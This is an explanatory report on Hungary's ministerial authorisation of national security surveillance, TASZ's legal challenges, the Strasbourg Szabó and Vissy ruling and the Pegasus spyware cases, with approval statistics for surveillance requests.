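# The Hungarian Civil Liberties Union (TASZ) on Hungary's national security surveillance law

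## How does Hungary authorise secret surveillance for national security, and what does TASZ object to?

In Hungary the justice minister, not a judge, authorises most of the phone tapping, bugging and secret searches that the intelligence services carry out for national security. The Hungarian Civil Liberties Union, known as TASZ after its Hungarian name, Társaság a Szabadságjogokért, argues that this breaches human rights because a politician gives the permission, nobody independent monitors how the services use it, and the people under surveillance have no workable way to challenge it later.

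TASZ gives free legal help to several thousand people a year and represents clients in several dozen court cases. Surveillance is one of its main fields, and *Jogi kontroll, alapjogvédelem, valódi nemzetbiztonság* (Remport and Vissy, 2026), a paper demanding reforms, describes its work there. TASZ represents seven people, including journalists, a lawyer and an activist, whom it regards as victims of Pegasus, phone spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group. Their cases are before Hungarian courts, the data protection authority (NAIH), the Constitutional Court and the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. TASZ says one suit is the first in which a Hungarian civil court has had to examine whether the state lawfully handled classified personal data that probably came from secret surveillance. TASZ also reports regularly to the Committee of Ministers, the Council of Europe body that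 supervises whether states carry out Strasbourg judgments, and it worked with the European Parliament's committee of inquiry into Pegasus.

TASZ took on most of its Pegasus cases expecting to lose, according to *A jogállam egy Tisza-kormány alatt is ott kezdődik* (Hüttl, 2026), which Máté Szabó co-wrote. It wanted to extract fragments of information about a secret system and preserve them for a later inquiry. For the same reason, it sued the Justice Ministry for data on how ministers handle surveillance requests, a case that took years.

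The leading judgment in this field is the European Court of Human Rights' *Szabó and Vissy v. Hungary* (2016). Máté Szabó and Beatrix Vissy worked at another watchdog, the Eötvös Károly Institute, when they applied to the court in 2014, so the case did not begin with TASZ. After the ruling, *Judicial Warrants Are Required for Government Surveillance*, published by TASZ (HCLU in English), presented them as TASZ's director of programmes and one of its lawyers.

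### Two tracks

Like most European countries, Hungary regulates surveillance for law enforcement separately from surveillance for national security, according to a 2018 briefing by the parliamentary library (Országgyűlési Könyvtár). For law enforcement, the authorities must suspect a serious crime listed in the law, and a judge must approve the most intrusive methods before they are used. Surveillance for national security requires no suspicion of a crime. A national security service has to show that it needs the information for one of its statutory tasks and cannot get it any other way, and the justice minister usually decides whether to allow the surveillance.

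The Counter Terrorism Centre (TEK), a police body that dates from January 2011, uses both tracks. Under section 7/E(2) of the Police Act, TEK gathers information secretly to investigate particular crimes, follows the Act's own rules and asks a judge for authorisation. Subsection (3) applies when TEK works to prevent terrorist acts in the interest of national security, or collects foreign intelligence to rescue Hungarians from war zones and hostage-takers. The Police Act has no procedure of its own for those tasks. It requires TEK to follow sections 53 to 60 of the National Security Act, which governs the intelligence services, and to get authorisation from the justice minister.

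The European Court of Human Rights quoted this wording in 2016. The Országgyűlés, Hungary's parliament, has since reworded some of the section's text on TEK's tasks in criminal matters. TEK continued to use the ministerial route. In *Törvényesen füleltek-e az Orbán-rendszer titkosszolgálatai?*, Telkes (2026) counted 3,740 TEK requests to justice ministers over sixteen years, the second-highest number of any body.

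Szabó and Vissy had already described the differences between criminal and national security surveillance in a 2012 complaint to the Constitutional Court. Besides noting that national security surveillance required neither a link to a crime nor a judge's approval, they pointed out that a court had to give detailed reasons for its order, while the minister gave none. The authorities also had to destroy irrelevant material from criminal surveillance within eight days, but no such deadline applied in national security cases.

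The Constitutional Court rejected most of the complaint in 2013, and its reasoning remains the main principled defence of having two tracks. It held that national security tasks are much broader than investigating crimes. The services look for dangers that may never amount to an offence, so a test based on a suspected crime would not fit. This explains why the grounds for surveillance differ, but it is a weaker reason for having a minister apply them, since a judge could apply the broader grounds too. On the minister's role, the court relied on other safeguards, chiefly parliament's National Security Committee and the ombudsman.

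### The services, their ministers and the judge's share

TEK belongs to the police, whereas the five national security services come under the *1995. évi CXXV. törvény a nemzetbiztonsági szolgálatokról* (1995), the National Security Act. The copy on the government's website is undated, but it contains new vetting rules like those in Act CXXVII of 2025, listed in the official gazette, Magyar Közlöny (2025). It therefore shows the law as of about December 2025.

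| Body | Main work | Minister who directs it | Who authorises its most intrusive methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information Office | Foreign intelligence | Minister for civilian intelligence | Justice minister |
| Constitution Protection Office | Counter-espionage, protection of the constitutional order | Minister for the civilian security services | Justice minister or a judge, depending on the task |
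| Military National Security Service | Military intelligence and counter-intelligence | Defence minister | Justice minister or a judge, depending on the task |
| Special Service for National Security | Technical surveillance on behalf of other bodies | Minister for the civilian security services | Justice minister, for protecting its own sites and vetting staff |
| National Information Centre | Analysis and reports for the government | Minister for the civilian security services | Cannot submit a request |
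| TEK (police) | Counter-terrorism | Minister for policing | Judge under section 7/E (2), justice minister under 7/E (3) |

The English names of the first four services come from the official translation of the National Assembly's *Act CXXV of 1995 on national security services* (1995), as in force in January 2022. At that time the fifth service was the Counter-Terrorism Information and Criminal Analysis Centre. The Act identifies ministers by their responsibilities, not by name. Gondola's *Ügynökakták* (2026) names Márta Görög as justice minister in September 2026.

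Under section 58(1) of the National Security Act, a judge appointed for the purpose by the president of the Budapest regional court decides on surveillance requests connected with certain tasks. For the Constitution Protection Office, these include countering covert attempts to overturn the legal order by unlawful means, covert threats to the country's economic and financial security, and drug and arms trafficking, as well as detecting listed offences such as crimes against the state and some forms of corruption. The military service has a similar list, which also covers terrorism. The justice minister decides on everything else, which covers all foreign intelligence, counter-espionage, the protection of government institutions and the vetting of officials. Remport and Vissy write in the TASZ paper that surveillance for national security goes ahead without any judicial authorisation. Hüttl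 is more exact, writing in July 2026 that the minister decides "as a rule".

The division between judge and minister produces some odd results. The military service needs a judge's authorisation to investigate terrorism within its own field, while TEK, on the 2016 wording, needs only the minister's when it does so for national security. The minister also authorises surveillance for a very broad task of the Constitution Protection Office, countering foreign efforts that harm the country's political, economic, defence "or other important" interests. The same facts go to the minister if the office presents them as foreign interference of this kind, but to the judge if it presents them as a covert attempt to upset the legal order.

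### One request, step by step

A service first has to establish whether it needs permission from outside at all. Under section 54 of the National Security Act it can act on its own authority when it recruits informants, sets up cover institutions, follows people in secret or records what it sees. The same section lets it find out that a communication took place, identify the device and locate it. External authorisation, meaning permission from the judge or the minister, becomes necessary for the methods in section 56:

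- searching homes, vehicles and personal belongings in secret;
- watching or recording what happens inside private premises;
- opening post;
- reading or listening to the content of electronic communications;
- reading data held in a computer system, and planting the software or equipment that this requires.

The last method covers phone spyware. The version of section 56 that the Strasbourg court quoted in 2016 mentioned only detecting, recording and using the data. The current text expressly allows a service to place "electronic data" in the target system.

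The director general of the service then submits a request, which must state where the surveillance will take place and whom it concerns. It can identify people by name or as a group (a "range of persons", in the court's translation), so it need not name anyone. It must also specify the method, explain why it is necessary, and give the first and last day. The Act does not require the service to identify the product it will use. This may explain why the minister decides without knowing which technology the service has in mind, which Remport and Vissy report that TASZ learned in its Pegasus litigation. Without that knowledge, the minister can judge whether to permit access to a phone but has little basis for judging how intrusive the surveillance will be.

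The authoriser has 72 hours to approve the request or reject it as unfounded, and no appeal is possible. The Constitutional Court held in 2013 that the minister must give reasons, but section 58 still does not spell out this duty. According to Telkes, a state secretary can also stand in for the minister. Telkes adds that the requesting service keeps one copy of the paperwork and the Justice Ministry another, and that the Special Service for National Security, which carries out the technical work, may start only when it has a copy signed by the minister. If Telkes is right, three institutions hold records of the same decision, which could help any later attempt to establish who was targeted.

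Permission lasts for up to 90 days. The judge or minister can extend it by another 90 at the director general's request, but the wording is unclear on whether they can do so more than once. Section 58(5) entitles a judge considering an extension to see what the surveillance has produced so far, but the minister has no such right and has to rely on what the service chooses to put in its request.

The service's director general can start surveillance without permission if waiting for it would plainly harm the service's work, provided that the request goes to the authoriser at the same time. The director general can do this only once per case, unless a new fact emerges that directly threatens national security. If the authoriser refuses the request, the service must stop at once and destroy what it has collected.

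In other cases the service must stop once it has achieved its aim, it can expect no further results, the permission runs out or the surveillance turns out to be unlawful. It does not have to destroy the material then. Section 50 requires deletion if holding the data is unlawful or "manifestly unnecessary", or if a court orders it. Otherwise the service can keep personal data from most of its intelligence work for up to 70 years after collection ends.

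Under section 58(6), the authoriser does not inform the target of the surveillance, and the Act contains no duty to do so later, when secrecy is no longer needed. If someone asks a service what data it holds, the service may refuse to answer on national security grounds. It reports these refusals to NAIH once a year.

### TASZ's three claims

**The authoriser is not independent.** One member of the government directs the service that requests surveillance, and the justice minister, a member of the same government, decides whether to allow it. Remport and Vissy argue that the two share a political interest, and that this explains why the minister approves every request. "Every" is a slight exaggeration, since Népszava's *Kiadták az adatokat, csaknem 19 ezer titkos megfigyelést engedélyeztek* (2026) reports 50 refusals against 18,906 approvals between 2010 and April 2026. The objection to the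 structure holds regardless of the count, because a justice minister who refuses is overruling a cabinet colleague, in secret, with no outside body to support the decision. In its English summary of the Strasbourg case, TASZ asked for control independent of the government, "preferably judicial", which leaves some room for an authoriser other than a court.

**TASZ objects that nobody outside government checks the surveillance while it runs.** This is true of routine operations but too strong as a description of the statute. On the ministerial track, the service itself decides whether it has achieved its aim and whether it should stop. Parliament's National Security Committee, which an opposition member always chairs, can question ministers about the authorisation procedure, inspect files and hear intelligence officers. But the Act does not require anyone to tell the committee about an ordinary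 operation, so no outsider knows there is anything to check. The minister must notify the committee immediately only if a service starts collecting information on a member of parliament, a minority spokesperson or a relative who lives with them. The government can also withhold details that would expose a source or a method, and the committee needs a two-thirds vote to obtain details of methods when it investigates unlawful conduct. Remport and Vissy say that the former governing majority made the committee's work impossible in practice.

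**The target has no effective remedy afterwards.** Someone who suspects surveillance can complain to the minister who directs the service. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the National Security Committee can take up the complaint, but only if at least a third of its members consider it serious enough. Even then, section 18(4) requires the committee to word its reply so that the complainant cannot infer whether any surveillance took place. Targets can in principle go to court, since the Act provides for a court to order the deletion of data. But Remport and Vissy argue that people who never learn of the surveillance cannot prove it, and so cannot get a judge to examine it. The evidence is usually classified, and the official who classified it decides whether the target may see it.

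## What did the Strasbourg court decide in 2016, and why did the law stay the same?

On 12 January 2016 the European Court of Human Rights held unanimously that Hungary's rules on national security surveillance by TEK violated the right to private life. The law let a minister authorise surveillance of almost anyone, without a proper test of whether it was necessary, and gave the people affected no effective remedy. The Hungarian government accepted in 2017 that the law needed reform and drafted a bill, but never sent it to parliament. In July 2026 the Committee of Ministers was still supervising the case.

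### From the Police Act to Strasbourg

Parliament made counter-terrorism a police task in 2010 and amended section 7/E of the Police Act with Act CCVII of 2011. Under subsection (3) of that section, TEK's national security requests go to the justice minister.

Máté Szabó and Beatrix Vissy challenged that provision in a constitutional complaint on 15 June 2012. The Constitutional Court dismissed most of the complaint on 18 November 2013. The official gazette published the decision four days later as 32/2013. (XI. 22.) AB.

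The constitutional judges reasoned that averting threats to national security requires political decisions, which belong to the executive. Yet they also read the Strasbourg case law as requiring bodies independent of the executive to control surveillance when it is ordered, while it runs and after it ends. In their view, parliament's National Security Committee and the ombudsman met that requirement, and the National Security Act already obliged the services to delete irrelevant data. Szabó and Vissy won on one point, the minister's duty to give reasons. The judges noted that a service's request contains only security arguments, and that the overseers cannot review a decision without knowing the reasons for it.

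The ruling therefore depended on the two overseers doing their job, but in July 2014 the ombudsman's office confirmed to the applicants that it had never looked into secret surveillance.

Szabó and Vissy had already applied to Strasbourg on 13 May 2014, when they were on the staff of the Eötvös Károly Institute. Szabó moved to TASZ later that year and Vissy in 2016, according to TASZ's *Communication under Rule 9.2 of the Rules of the Committee of Ministers* (2022), which the two drafted.

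### Complaining without proof of surveillance

An applicant in Strasbourg normally has to show that the state has applied a law to them, which people under secret surveillance can rarely do. Since *Klass and Others v. Germany* (1978), the Court has therefore accepted, under certain conditions, that the mere existence of a surveillance law can make someone a victim. In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia*, decided a month before the Hungarian case, its Grand Chamber settled on considering whether the law could affect the applicant and whether the applicant has an effective domestic remedy. The Court examines the law more closely when the remedies are weaker.

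The Hungarian government did not formally contest this approach, but denied that a watchdog's staff had more to fear than anyone else. In paragraph 38 the Court accepted that fear of surveillance could affect a watchdog's work, which it had compared to journalism in a 2009 case brought by TASZ. But it did not rest its decision on that point, because the law directly affected every user of communication systems and every home. In paragraph 39 it added that people who suspected interception had no independent body to complain to.

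Because the case reached Strasbourg this way, the Court reviewed the legislation and its safeguards. It made no finding that TEK had watched Szabó and Vissy or had abused its powers against anyone.

### What the Court found wrong with the law

The Court rejected one of the applicants' arguments, that the law was too vague about when TEK could use surveillance. It held in paragraph 64 that "terrorist acts" and rescue operations were clear enough grounds. A state does not have to list every situation that might justify surveillance.

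The law was much looser about whom TEK could watch. A request could identify its targets as a "range of persons", and the Court objected in paragraph 67 that this might include anybody. TEK did not have to show any actual or presumed link between those people and a terrorist threat. The Court added in paragraph 69 that it could not rule out large-scale interception under such broad provisions.

A service had to argue in its request to the minister that the surveillance was necessary, but the court found that argument alone was not enough (paragraph 71). The law did not require TEK to supply supporting material or a factual basis for suspecting the individual target, so the minister could not properly weigh the intrusion against its purpose.

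In paragraph 73, the Court called instead for a two-part test of strict necessity. Surveillance must be strictly necessary, in general, to safeguard democratic institutions, and also strictly necessary to obtain vital intelligence in the individual operation. A real terrorist threat could satisfy the first part without justifying the tapping of a particular phone.

In paragraph 74 the Court criticised the unclear wording on repeated extensions as open to abuse. In paragraph 75 it accepted that the justice minister, who applies the necessity test, appeared formally independent of TEK and of the interior minister above it. But it called the justice minister's supervision "eminently political" and inherently incapable of ensuring an assessment of strict necessity.

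Supervision after the event did not make up for these faults. The minister reported to the National Security Committee at least twice a year, but in general terms and apparently not in public. The Court doubted, in paragraph 82, that the committee could redress an individual grievance or influence operations, since it did not appear to have detailed access to documents. Complaints went first to the interior minister, whom the Court did not consider independent enough. The Court also said, in paragraph 86, that the state should tell people they were under surveillance once it can do so without defeating the purpose of the surveillance. Hungary never told them, so they had little chance of using any complaint procedure. The government had to show that its system worked in practice, but it gave the Court no examples.

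Formally, the judgment covers only TEK's surveillance under section 7/E(3). But most of the faults were in the National Security Act, whose procedure the intelligence services also use. Fixing the rules only for TEK would have left the same faults in place for those services.

### Does the judgment require a judge?

The government's main defence was that a minister is better placed than a judge to decide on surveillance requests. It argued that judges check requests against legal rules, and that nobody could write exact rules for national security. Because the decision depends on the country's security interests and on domestic and foreign politics, the government said, it should be made by someone who bears political responsibility for it. The government relied on a 2007 report by the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, which describes how hard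 courts find it to control security services. But the same report also describes an "obvious advantage" of prior judicial authorisation, because a service then has to convince an independent person.

In paragraph 76 the Court conceded that the government's view might be arguable "from an operational standpoint", but it doubted that a minister was better at judging strict necessity. It added that Hungary had never subjected anti-terrorism surveillance to judicial control, so nobody could assess the advantages or drawbacks. This also weakens the Court's own position, since it had no Hungarian evidence that judges would do better. A stronger reply to the government is that the National Security Act already sends some requests to a judge, including those about covert attempts to overturn the legal order, a ground hardly more exact than the ones left to the minister.

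TASZ published its English summary of the ruling under the headline "Judicial Warrants Are Required for Government Surveillance". The Court did not go that far. Paragraph 77 contains several distinct propositions:

- A non-judicial body may authorise phone tapping if it is sufficiently independent of the executive.
- The Court's default is an independent controller, "normally a judge with special expertise", and it will examine any substitute closely.
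- Prior authorisation of this kind is "not an absolute requirement per se", because extensive judicial oversight afterwards may compensate for its absence.
- Some surveillance, including surveillance aimed at the media, does need a judge or a similar body beforehand, since no later review can make a journalist's source confidential again.
- Supervision by a politically responsible minister does not provide the necessary guarantees.

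Hungary could therefore have had a court or another independent authority authorise surveillance. It might also have kept the minister and added thorough judicial review afterwards. The Court had accepted an arrangement of that kind in *Kennedy v. the United Kingdom* (2010), where a minister signed the warrants, although the final point in the list makes this the riskiest choice. Hungary could not keep a system in which a minister authorised surveillance and no court ever reviewed the decision.

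TASZ's headline has some support in the text. In paragraph 73, the Court described how prior judicial authorisation would restrain the services and said that the need for safeguards could be satisfied "only in this way". Read alone, that sentence sounds like a requirement, which does not fit easily with paragraph 77. Paragraph 77 is more detailed and is the better guide. TASZ's formal demands are also closer to it than the headline is. In 2022, TASZ asked for "an independent body, preferably the courts".

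Requiring a judge's authorisation would not have to delay urgent operations. The Court accepted in paragraphs 80 and 81 of its judgment that this requirement can waste time in an emergency. But it considered the service director's existing power to start surveillance for up to 72 hours sufficient for such cases, provided that a review follows.

### The remedy and the separate opinion

The Court found a violation of Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life, home and correspondence. The absence of remedies in Hungary was one of the reasons. The Court still found no violation of Article 13, the right to an effective remedy, because that article does not entitle people to a remedy against the state of the law itself (paragraph 93). It saw no need to examine the complaint under Article 6, the right to a fair trial.

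Szabó and Vissy had each asked for €10,000 in damages. The Court awarded no damages because it considered the finding of a violation sufficient redress, but it granted them €4,000 jointly for costs.

Judge Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque agreed with the result but wrote separately to criticise the reasoning. He mainly objected that the Court had required only an "individual suspicion" against the target, whereas the Grand Chamber had required a "reasonable suspicion" in *Roman Zakharov*. He feared that even a judge would merely rubber-stamp requests under such a low threshold. He also thought it was inconsistent to combine this threshold with a test of strict necessity, which was more demanding than the Grand Chamber's own test. He was firmer than his colleagues in wanting judicial authorisation and review treated as a fundamental guarantee. He called on the Grand Chamber to correct the Court's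 approach, but it did not take up the case, and the judgment became final on 6 June 2016.

### The draft of 2017 and the reasons for delay

At first the government moved towards reform. The Interior Ministry consulted NAIH, the data protection authority, in October 2016, and the government sent the Committee of Ministers an action plan in February 2017. That August the ministry published a draft law. It would have clarified the conditions for surveillance, involved NAIH in authorisation and let it investigate whether operations were legal, both during and after them, on request or on its own initiative. TASZ thought the draft fell short of the judgment but would have added essential safeguards. The draft stalled in consultations within the government and never reached parliament.

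In a new action plan, submitted in January 2021, the government gave four reasons for needing more time:

1. The Court had identified more problems than the applicants had complained about.
2. Its findings on their original complaint, the lack of judicial authorisation, were ambiguous.
3. Other Hungarian cases pending in Strasbourg would settle open questions, including whether NAIH's powers were a sufficient safeguard.
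4. The Interior Ministry was still comparing the laws of other EU states.

The second reason has some merit, given the tension between paragraphs 73 and 77. TASZ conceded in its January 2022 submission that the judgment does not prescribe an exact system for authorising surveillance. But it said this was because the Court lets states choose among lawful systems, and argued that this freedom does not excuse a government for choosing none of them. TASZ also listed the other faults, which were specific. Hungary could have introduced a duty to notify people, for example, without first deciding who should authorise surveillance. None of the four reasons explains why the government dropped a draft that it had already written.

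TASZ replied that the government had not once mentioned NAIH when it defended the case in 2014, although the authority had existed since 2012. This slightly overstates the point because, according to paragraph 44 of the judgment, the government did rely on control by the "Data Protection Ombudsman", the office that NAIH had replaced.

TASZ's account of NAIH's powers is more convincing. It accepted that NAIH is more independent than the justice minister, but noted that the prime minister chooses its head, whom the president then appoints for nine years. When NAIH investigates the security services, it may not see several kinds of document, including those that would reveal a source, describe how surveillance equipment works or breach obligations to foreign partner services. If a file contains even one protected detail, NAIH may not see any of it. It can then only ask the responsible minister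 to examine the file and report back, and must give the minister at least thirty days, so it depends on a member of the government it is supposed to check. People who do not know that a service has watched them also have little to put in a complaint.

In its submission, TASZ misread the judgment on one point. It cited paragraph 84 for the claim that the National Security Committee had never dealt with an individual case, but that paragraph concerns the ombudsman. The applicants had made the same claim about the committee, but the Court criticised the committee on other grounds. The error does not affect TASZ's conclusion that by 2022 no reform was under way. TASZ asked the Committee of Ministers to press for independent authorisation of surveillance, precise conditions for its use and a duty to notify people afterwards. It argued that the Pegasus scandal, which had broken six months earlier,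 showed the harm caused by delay.

### Why the Committee of Ministers could press but not compel

The Court ruled against Hungary again on 29 September 2022, in *Hüttl v. Hungary*. The Committee of Ministers' *Interim Resolution CM/ResDH(2023)33* (2023) groups the case with *Szabó and Vissy* and attributes both violations of Article 8 to the same inadequate legislation. NAIH's powers had been part of Hungarian law throughout but had not been enough to make it comply with Article 8, which undermined the government's third reason for waiting.

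The following month, Hungarian officials told a Council of Europe mission in Budapest that they were preparing legislation, but nothing in writing followed. In its interim resolution of 9 March 2023, almost seven years after the judgment became final, the Committee expressed its "deepest concern" at this. It urged Hungary to correct all the shortcomings without further delay, set a timetable and present a draft law. It also asked for an updated action plan by 30 September 2023 and agreed to return to the cases by June 2024. According to the Council of Europe's *The Committee of Ministers urges Hungary to align law on secret surveillance* (2023), the Committee uses interim resolutions for complex situations that need special attention.

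Such a resolution adds political pressure to an existing duty. The Council of Europe's *Implementing ECHR rulings* (2026) explains that Article 46 of the Convention makes the Court's judgments binding, and that all 46 member states sit on the Committee that supervises how they are carried out. The Committee works from information sent by governments, civil society groups and others. It can demand plans, set deadlines and criticise a state publicly. With a two-thirds majority it can also ask the Court to rule that a state has failed to carry out a judgment, but the matter then returns to the Committee. Neither body can amend a Hungarian statute, because that takes a vote in the Hungarian parliament. The Court's award also put little financial pressure on the government, which owed the applicants no further money once it had paid €4,000 in costs, however long the reform took.

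Council of Europe officials also tried to persuade the Hungarian government in person. The Council of Europe's *High-level visit to Hungary on the execution of the European Court’s judgments* describes talks on the case with state secretaries from the Prime Minister's Office and the Interior Ministry, and a deputy state secretary from the Justice Ministry.

The Hungarian parliament amended the National Security Act in these years, notably adding an express power to plant data in a target's computer system. But the justice minister kept the power to authorise TEK's national security surveillance, the rules on repeated extensions remained unclear, and people still had no right to learn afterwards that they had been under surveillance.

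A further judgment, *Klaudia Csikós v. Hungary*, became final on 28 February 2025. The Court found violations of privacy and freedom of expression because a journalist had been unable to challenge alleged surveillance aimed at revealing her sources. The Committee examined the case together with the *Szabó and Vissy* group on 9–11 June 2026, about a month after Hungary's new government took office, and adopted a decision, according to the Council of Europe's *Cases examined at 1563rd meeting (HR) from 9-11 June 2026* (2026). It was an ordinary decision; the meeting's only interim resolution concerned Azerbaijan.

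The Council of Europe's *Table of cases under enhanced supervision of the Committee of Ministers* (2026), updated in July, still classifies *Szabó and Vissy* as a "complex problem". The latest information it lists for the case arrived in March 2026, before the change of government.

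## Did ministerial authorisation make the Pegasus surveillance possible?

Ministerial authorisation gave the Hungarian services a legal way to use Pegasus against journalists and other critics of the government. Justice ministers almost never refused a surveillance request, and they did not know which technology the service would use. But it is uncertain whether a judge would have stopped these operations, and the services' reasons for watching TASZ's clients were still secret in August 2026.

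### The revelations of 2021

The scandal broke on 18 July 2021, when journalists in several countries published the findings of the Pegasus Project, an investigation led by the Paris organisation Forbidden Stories. Direkt36, the investigative news site that covered the Hungarian part of the project, describes the next two years in *What happened in Hungary since the Pegasus spyware revelations*. Szabolcs Panyi, who wrote the article, was a target of the spyware and is a client of TASZ, so he is not a neutral witness.

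The journalists started from a leaked list of more than 50,000 phone numbers that NSO's government customers had selected, about 300 of them Hungarian. A number's presence on the list shows that a customer was interested in the phone, but not that anyone tried to hack it. One number belonged to an officer of the Special Service for National Security who, Direkt36 believes, was probably testing the spyware on his own phone. The Hungarian targets the site identified included journalists, media owners, lawyers and opposition politicians, but also senior security officers and the president's bodyguards. A counter-intelligence service might have good reason to check the last two groups, so the list as a whole does not prove a political motive.

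Forensic evidence exists for far fewer phones. Amnesty International's Security Lab and Citizen Lab in Canada examined devices and found traces of Pegasus on some. These traces are much better evidence of an attack than a phone number on a list, but they do not show which service asked for the surveillance, who approved it or why.

The Hungarian government at first denied everything. Then Lajos Kósa, a senior MP for the governing party, Fidesz, told a television reporter that the Interior Ministry had bought Pegasus. According to Direkt36, the buyer was actually the Special Service, which the ministry oversaw and which ran the spyware for the other services. In early 2022, according to The Budapest Times, NAIH president Attila Péterfalvi confirmed that the services had used Pegasus in "several cases" reported by the press. After that, the dispute was mainly about whether the surveillance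 was justified.

### TASZ's clients and their cases

TASZ announced its legal campaign in January 2022 on behalf of six people, and soon had seven clients. *The Hungarian Government does everything to cover up the Pegasus affair*, which TASZ published a year after the revelations, lists them:

- Szabolcs Panyi, the Direkt36 journalist;
- Brigitta Csikász, a journalist who exposed corruption;
- Dávid Dercsényi, a journalist who wrote about a Syrian man convicted of terrorism in Hungary;
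- Dániel Németh, a journalist who photographed the foreign minister on a billionaire's yacht;
- Adrien Beauduin, a Belgian student who took part in protests over the Central European University;
- Ilona Patócs, a lawyer who defended a man convicted in a murder case with possible links to politics;
- a private individual who wished to remain anonymous.

The evidence is not equally strong for all of them. In Beauduin's case, TASZ itself wrote of "attempted surveillance".

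TASZ tried every route it could find, in Hungary and abroad. The table lists the actions it had begun by mid-2022 and their results.

| Where TASZ went | What it brought | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ministers and parliament's National Security Committee | 11 complaints | No substantive result reported by TASZ |
| Ombudsman | A joint complaint | The ombudsman said the matter was NAIH's responsibility |
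| NAIH | 7 cases | NAIH found no wrongdoing, and TASZ went to court |
| Hungarian courts | 12 lawsuits, with more planned | Some partial wins |
| European Commission | A complaint that surveillance of Beauduin breached EU free movement law | The Commission rejected it in August 2022 |
| Israel's attorney general | A request to investigate the export licence for Pegasus | No outcome reported by TASZ |
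| European Court of Human Rights | Applications for almost 40 journalists and NGO workers who feared surveillance | The Court took up the case in February 2023 but could still declare it inadmissible |

The National Security Committee described its own work more favourably. Its representative told a European Parliament delegation in February 2023 that it had discussed several complaints behind closed doors, asked the ministers and services for information, and replied to the complainants in writing. By law, though, those replies could not reveal whether the complainants had been under surveillance.

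TASZ also asked the services directly for its clients' data. The Constitution Protection Office received 270 such requests from the public between 2018 and May 2022 and granted none. Access would have been of limited use to a journalist anyway because, as TASZ explains, people who gain it must sign a confidentiality agreement and can be prosecuted if they reveal what they read.

TASZ had to guess whom to sue, because a target does not know which service requested the surveillance. It sued the Constitution Protection Office and the Information Office. In November 2022 a court ordered the Constitution Protection Office to reconsider its refusal to give Panyi access. In Beauduin's case, a first-instance court ordered the national security agency to disclose whether it had processed his data, according to the PEGA Coalition, an international alliance against spyware abuse to which TASZ belongs.

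A third case reached the Constitutional Court. A client who reported Pegasus attacks on two phones had asked the Constitution Protection Office whether it held classified data about them. The office refused on national security grounds. The Budapest court ruled that it could check whether the office had followed the rules, but not whether there was a real risk to national security.

The client's lawyer replied that the term "national security" covered two interests. A service may need to watch a particular person because of a concrete danger, such as terrorism. It also has a general interest in preventing outsiders from mapping its files by sending many requests. If there was never a concrete danger, the lawyer argued, the general interest in secrecy only helps to hide an abuse.

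On 13 May 2025, the Constitutional Court (Alkotmánybíróság) annulled the Budapest judgment in its decision *IV/518/2024* (2025). It held that a service may not refuse a data request automatically, and that a court must examine whether the refusal is necessary and proportionate in the individual case. This was a change, since TASZ had complained in 2022 that the Constitutional Court declined to review such judgments at all. But the Constitutional Court added that its decision did not directly entitle the client to any data.

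TASZ calls a civil suit at the Budapest Regional Court (case 36.P.23.404/2025) the first of its kind in Hungary. Remport and Vissy described the suit in May 2026 but did not name the plaintiff or report a judgment.

### TASZ's argument, step by step

TASZ announced its campaign in *Pegasus case*, where it said the scandal proved that the dangers it had long warned about were real. Its argument that the law made the abuse possible has five steps, and some are better supported than others.

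1. **The Hungarian state used Pegasus against these people.** The forensic traces, NSO's practice of selling only to states and NAIH's confirmation make this very likely, although NAIH did not publicly say which cases it had confirmed.
2. **They were no threat to national security, and the government watched them because they were a nuisance to it.** TASZ calls the first part obvious. Its evidence is the clients' work and the government's habit of describing critics as foreign agents. This is suggestive, but it is not direct evidence of why a service made a particular request.
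3. **The justice minister authorised the surveillance.** NAIH examined about a hundred permits from the Justice Ministry and found them valid. Most of the cases that Direkt36 uncovered date from the time of László Trócsányi, who was justice minister before Judit Varga.
4. **The minister was not an effective check.** TASZ relies here on the minister's place in the government, the approval figures and what it learned in court about the procedure.
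5. **An independent authoriser would have done better.** TASZ has good reasons to expect this, but little Hungarian evidence for it.

The charge of abuse depends most on the second step, and the claim that ministerial authorisation was the cause depends most on the fifth. Counting permits cannot settle either step, but the figures show how ministers used their power.

### How often ministers refused

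TASZ sued the Justice Ministry and obtained figures for the period when the services probably used Pegasus. Hüttl reports that the ministry received 6,129 new requests between 1 January 2017 and 30 July 2021, or about 1,340 a year, and concludes that the minister's control was even more of a formality than the public had assumed.

Ministers approved 18,906 requests and refused 50 between 2010 and April 2026, an approval rate of about 99.7%. According to Népszava, these totals come from ministry data that the news site 24.hu published in July 2026. Telkes gives 18,906 as the number of requests, but the requests in his table add up to 18,956, which is the sum of the approvals and refusals.

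| Body | Requests | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution Protection Office | 10,403 | 30 |
| TEK | 3,740 | 3 |
| Information Office | 3,320 | 13 |
| Military National Security Service | 1,371 | 0 |
| Special Service for National Security | 122 | 0 |
| Total | 18,956 | 50 |

The refusals for the individual bodies add up to 46, not 50, and the published reports do not explain the difference, but it is too small to matter. If the two sets of figures count requests in the same way, ministers refused at most 50 of the 6,129 requests in TASZ's period and approved at least 99.2% of them.

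The number of permits also grew. Ministers issued 6,040 between 2002 and 2010, or 755 a year, according to Német (2026), in *Orbánék még a szocialistáknál is paranoiásabbak voltak*. Under Orbán's governments the average was 1,181 a year, 56% more. Német notes that the figures do not show how many people the services watched, or who they were. The Justice Ministry told 24.hu that it keeps no record of targets' professions, so nobody can tell from these statistics whether surveillance of journalists increased.

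Telkes sees a political pattern in the timing of the permits. Their number peaked in 2021, the year before an election, and did not jump after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, when counter-intelligence work should have increased. This is weak evidence, because the services could have moved their effort from one kind of target to another without changing the total, and one high year before one election could be a coincidence.

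### What a high approval rate can prove

An approval rate of nearly 100% could result from a minister who signs everything, or from a careful minister whose services have learned not to submit weak requests. Telkes describes a procedure in which the minister reads the file, questions the service's representative and announces the decision on the spot. A service could perhaps withdraw a doubtful request at that stage, and it would never be counted as a refusal.

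Judges decide some of the services' other requests, and in the first four months of 2023 they approved all 41, covering 83 people, according to XpatLoop's *2,645 People Under Surveillance by Secret Services in Hungary Since 2010* (2023). A very high approval rate is therefore not by itself a sign of political control. The sample is too small to show whether judges are as lenient as ministers, who refused about one request in 380 and so would usually approve 41 in a row too.

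Remport and Vissy accept that judicial authorisation alone does not necessarily protect people, and they write that statistics support this. In Poland, too, the services used Pegasus against opposition politicians although the law required a court's consent.

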